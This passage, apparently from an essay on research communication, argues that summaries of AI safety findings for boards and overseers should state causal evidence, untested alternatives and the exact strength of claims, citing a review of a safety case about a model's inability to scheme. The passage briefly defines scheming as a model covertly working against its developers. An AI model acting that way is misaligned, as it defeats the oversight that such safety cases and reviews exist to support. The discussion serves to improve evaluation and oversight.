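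A literature review needs the quotation and the study design for similar reasons. Untested alternatives deserve separate mention because, in the experiment by Hill and colleagues, naming a rival explanation lowered participants' belief in a causal link, whereas correlational wording did not. The summary for the board could read: "The version with refusal training gave 30 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, compared with 60 before. Engineers had also cleaned its training data, and nobody has tested either change alone." This is only a little longer than the original, and it prompts the board to ask whether refusal training caused the drop.

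Several of these items already appear in guidance for researchers. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the rung of their method, the rung of their claim, the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the cases to which the result applies. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers to state a level of evidence beside each headline claim, and to run an experiment that changes something inside the model before they assert a causal mechanism. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that even a sound trial supports a causal claim only for the sample and conditions studied. If authors supplied this information, a summariser would only have to copy it.

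Which sentence a summary quotes also matters, because a document can state its main claim at several strengths. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The main claim in the safety case's diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm. The abstract's wording was "almost certainly incapable", and the text often limited the claim to harm through scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The reviewers understood the diagram's broader claim to be intentional. These differences concern certainty and scope rather than causation, but an overseer given only the diagram's version would have approved a stronger claim than the abstract's.

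Nobody seems to have tested whether summaries with these items lead to better decisions. A direct test could use past findings that later experiments have confirmed or overturned. Half of the overseers would receive a one-sentence summary of each finding, and the other half the fuller version. The researchers would count how many ineffective interventions each group approved and how many effective ones it rejected.
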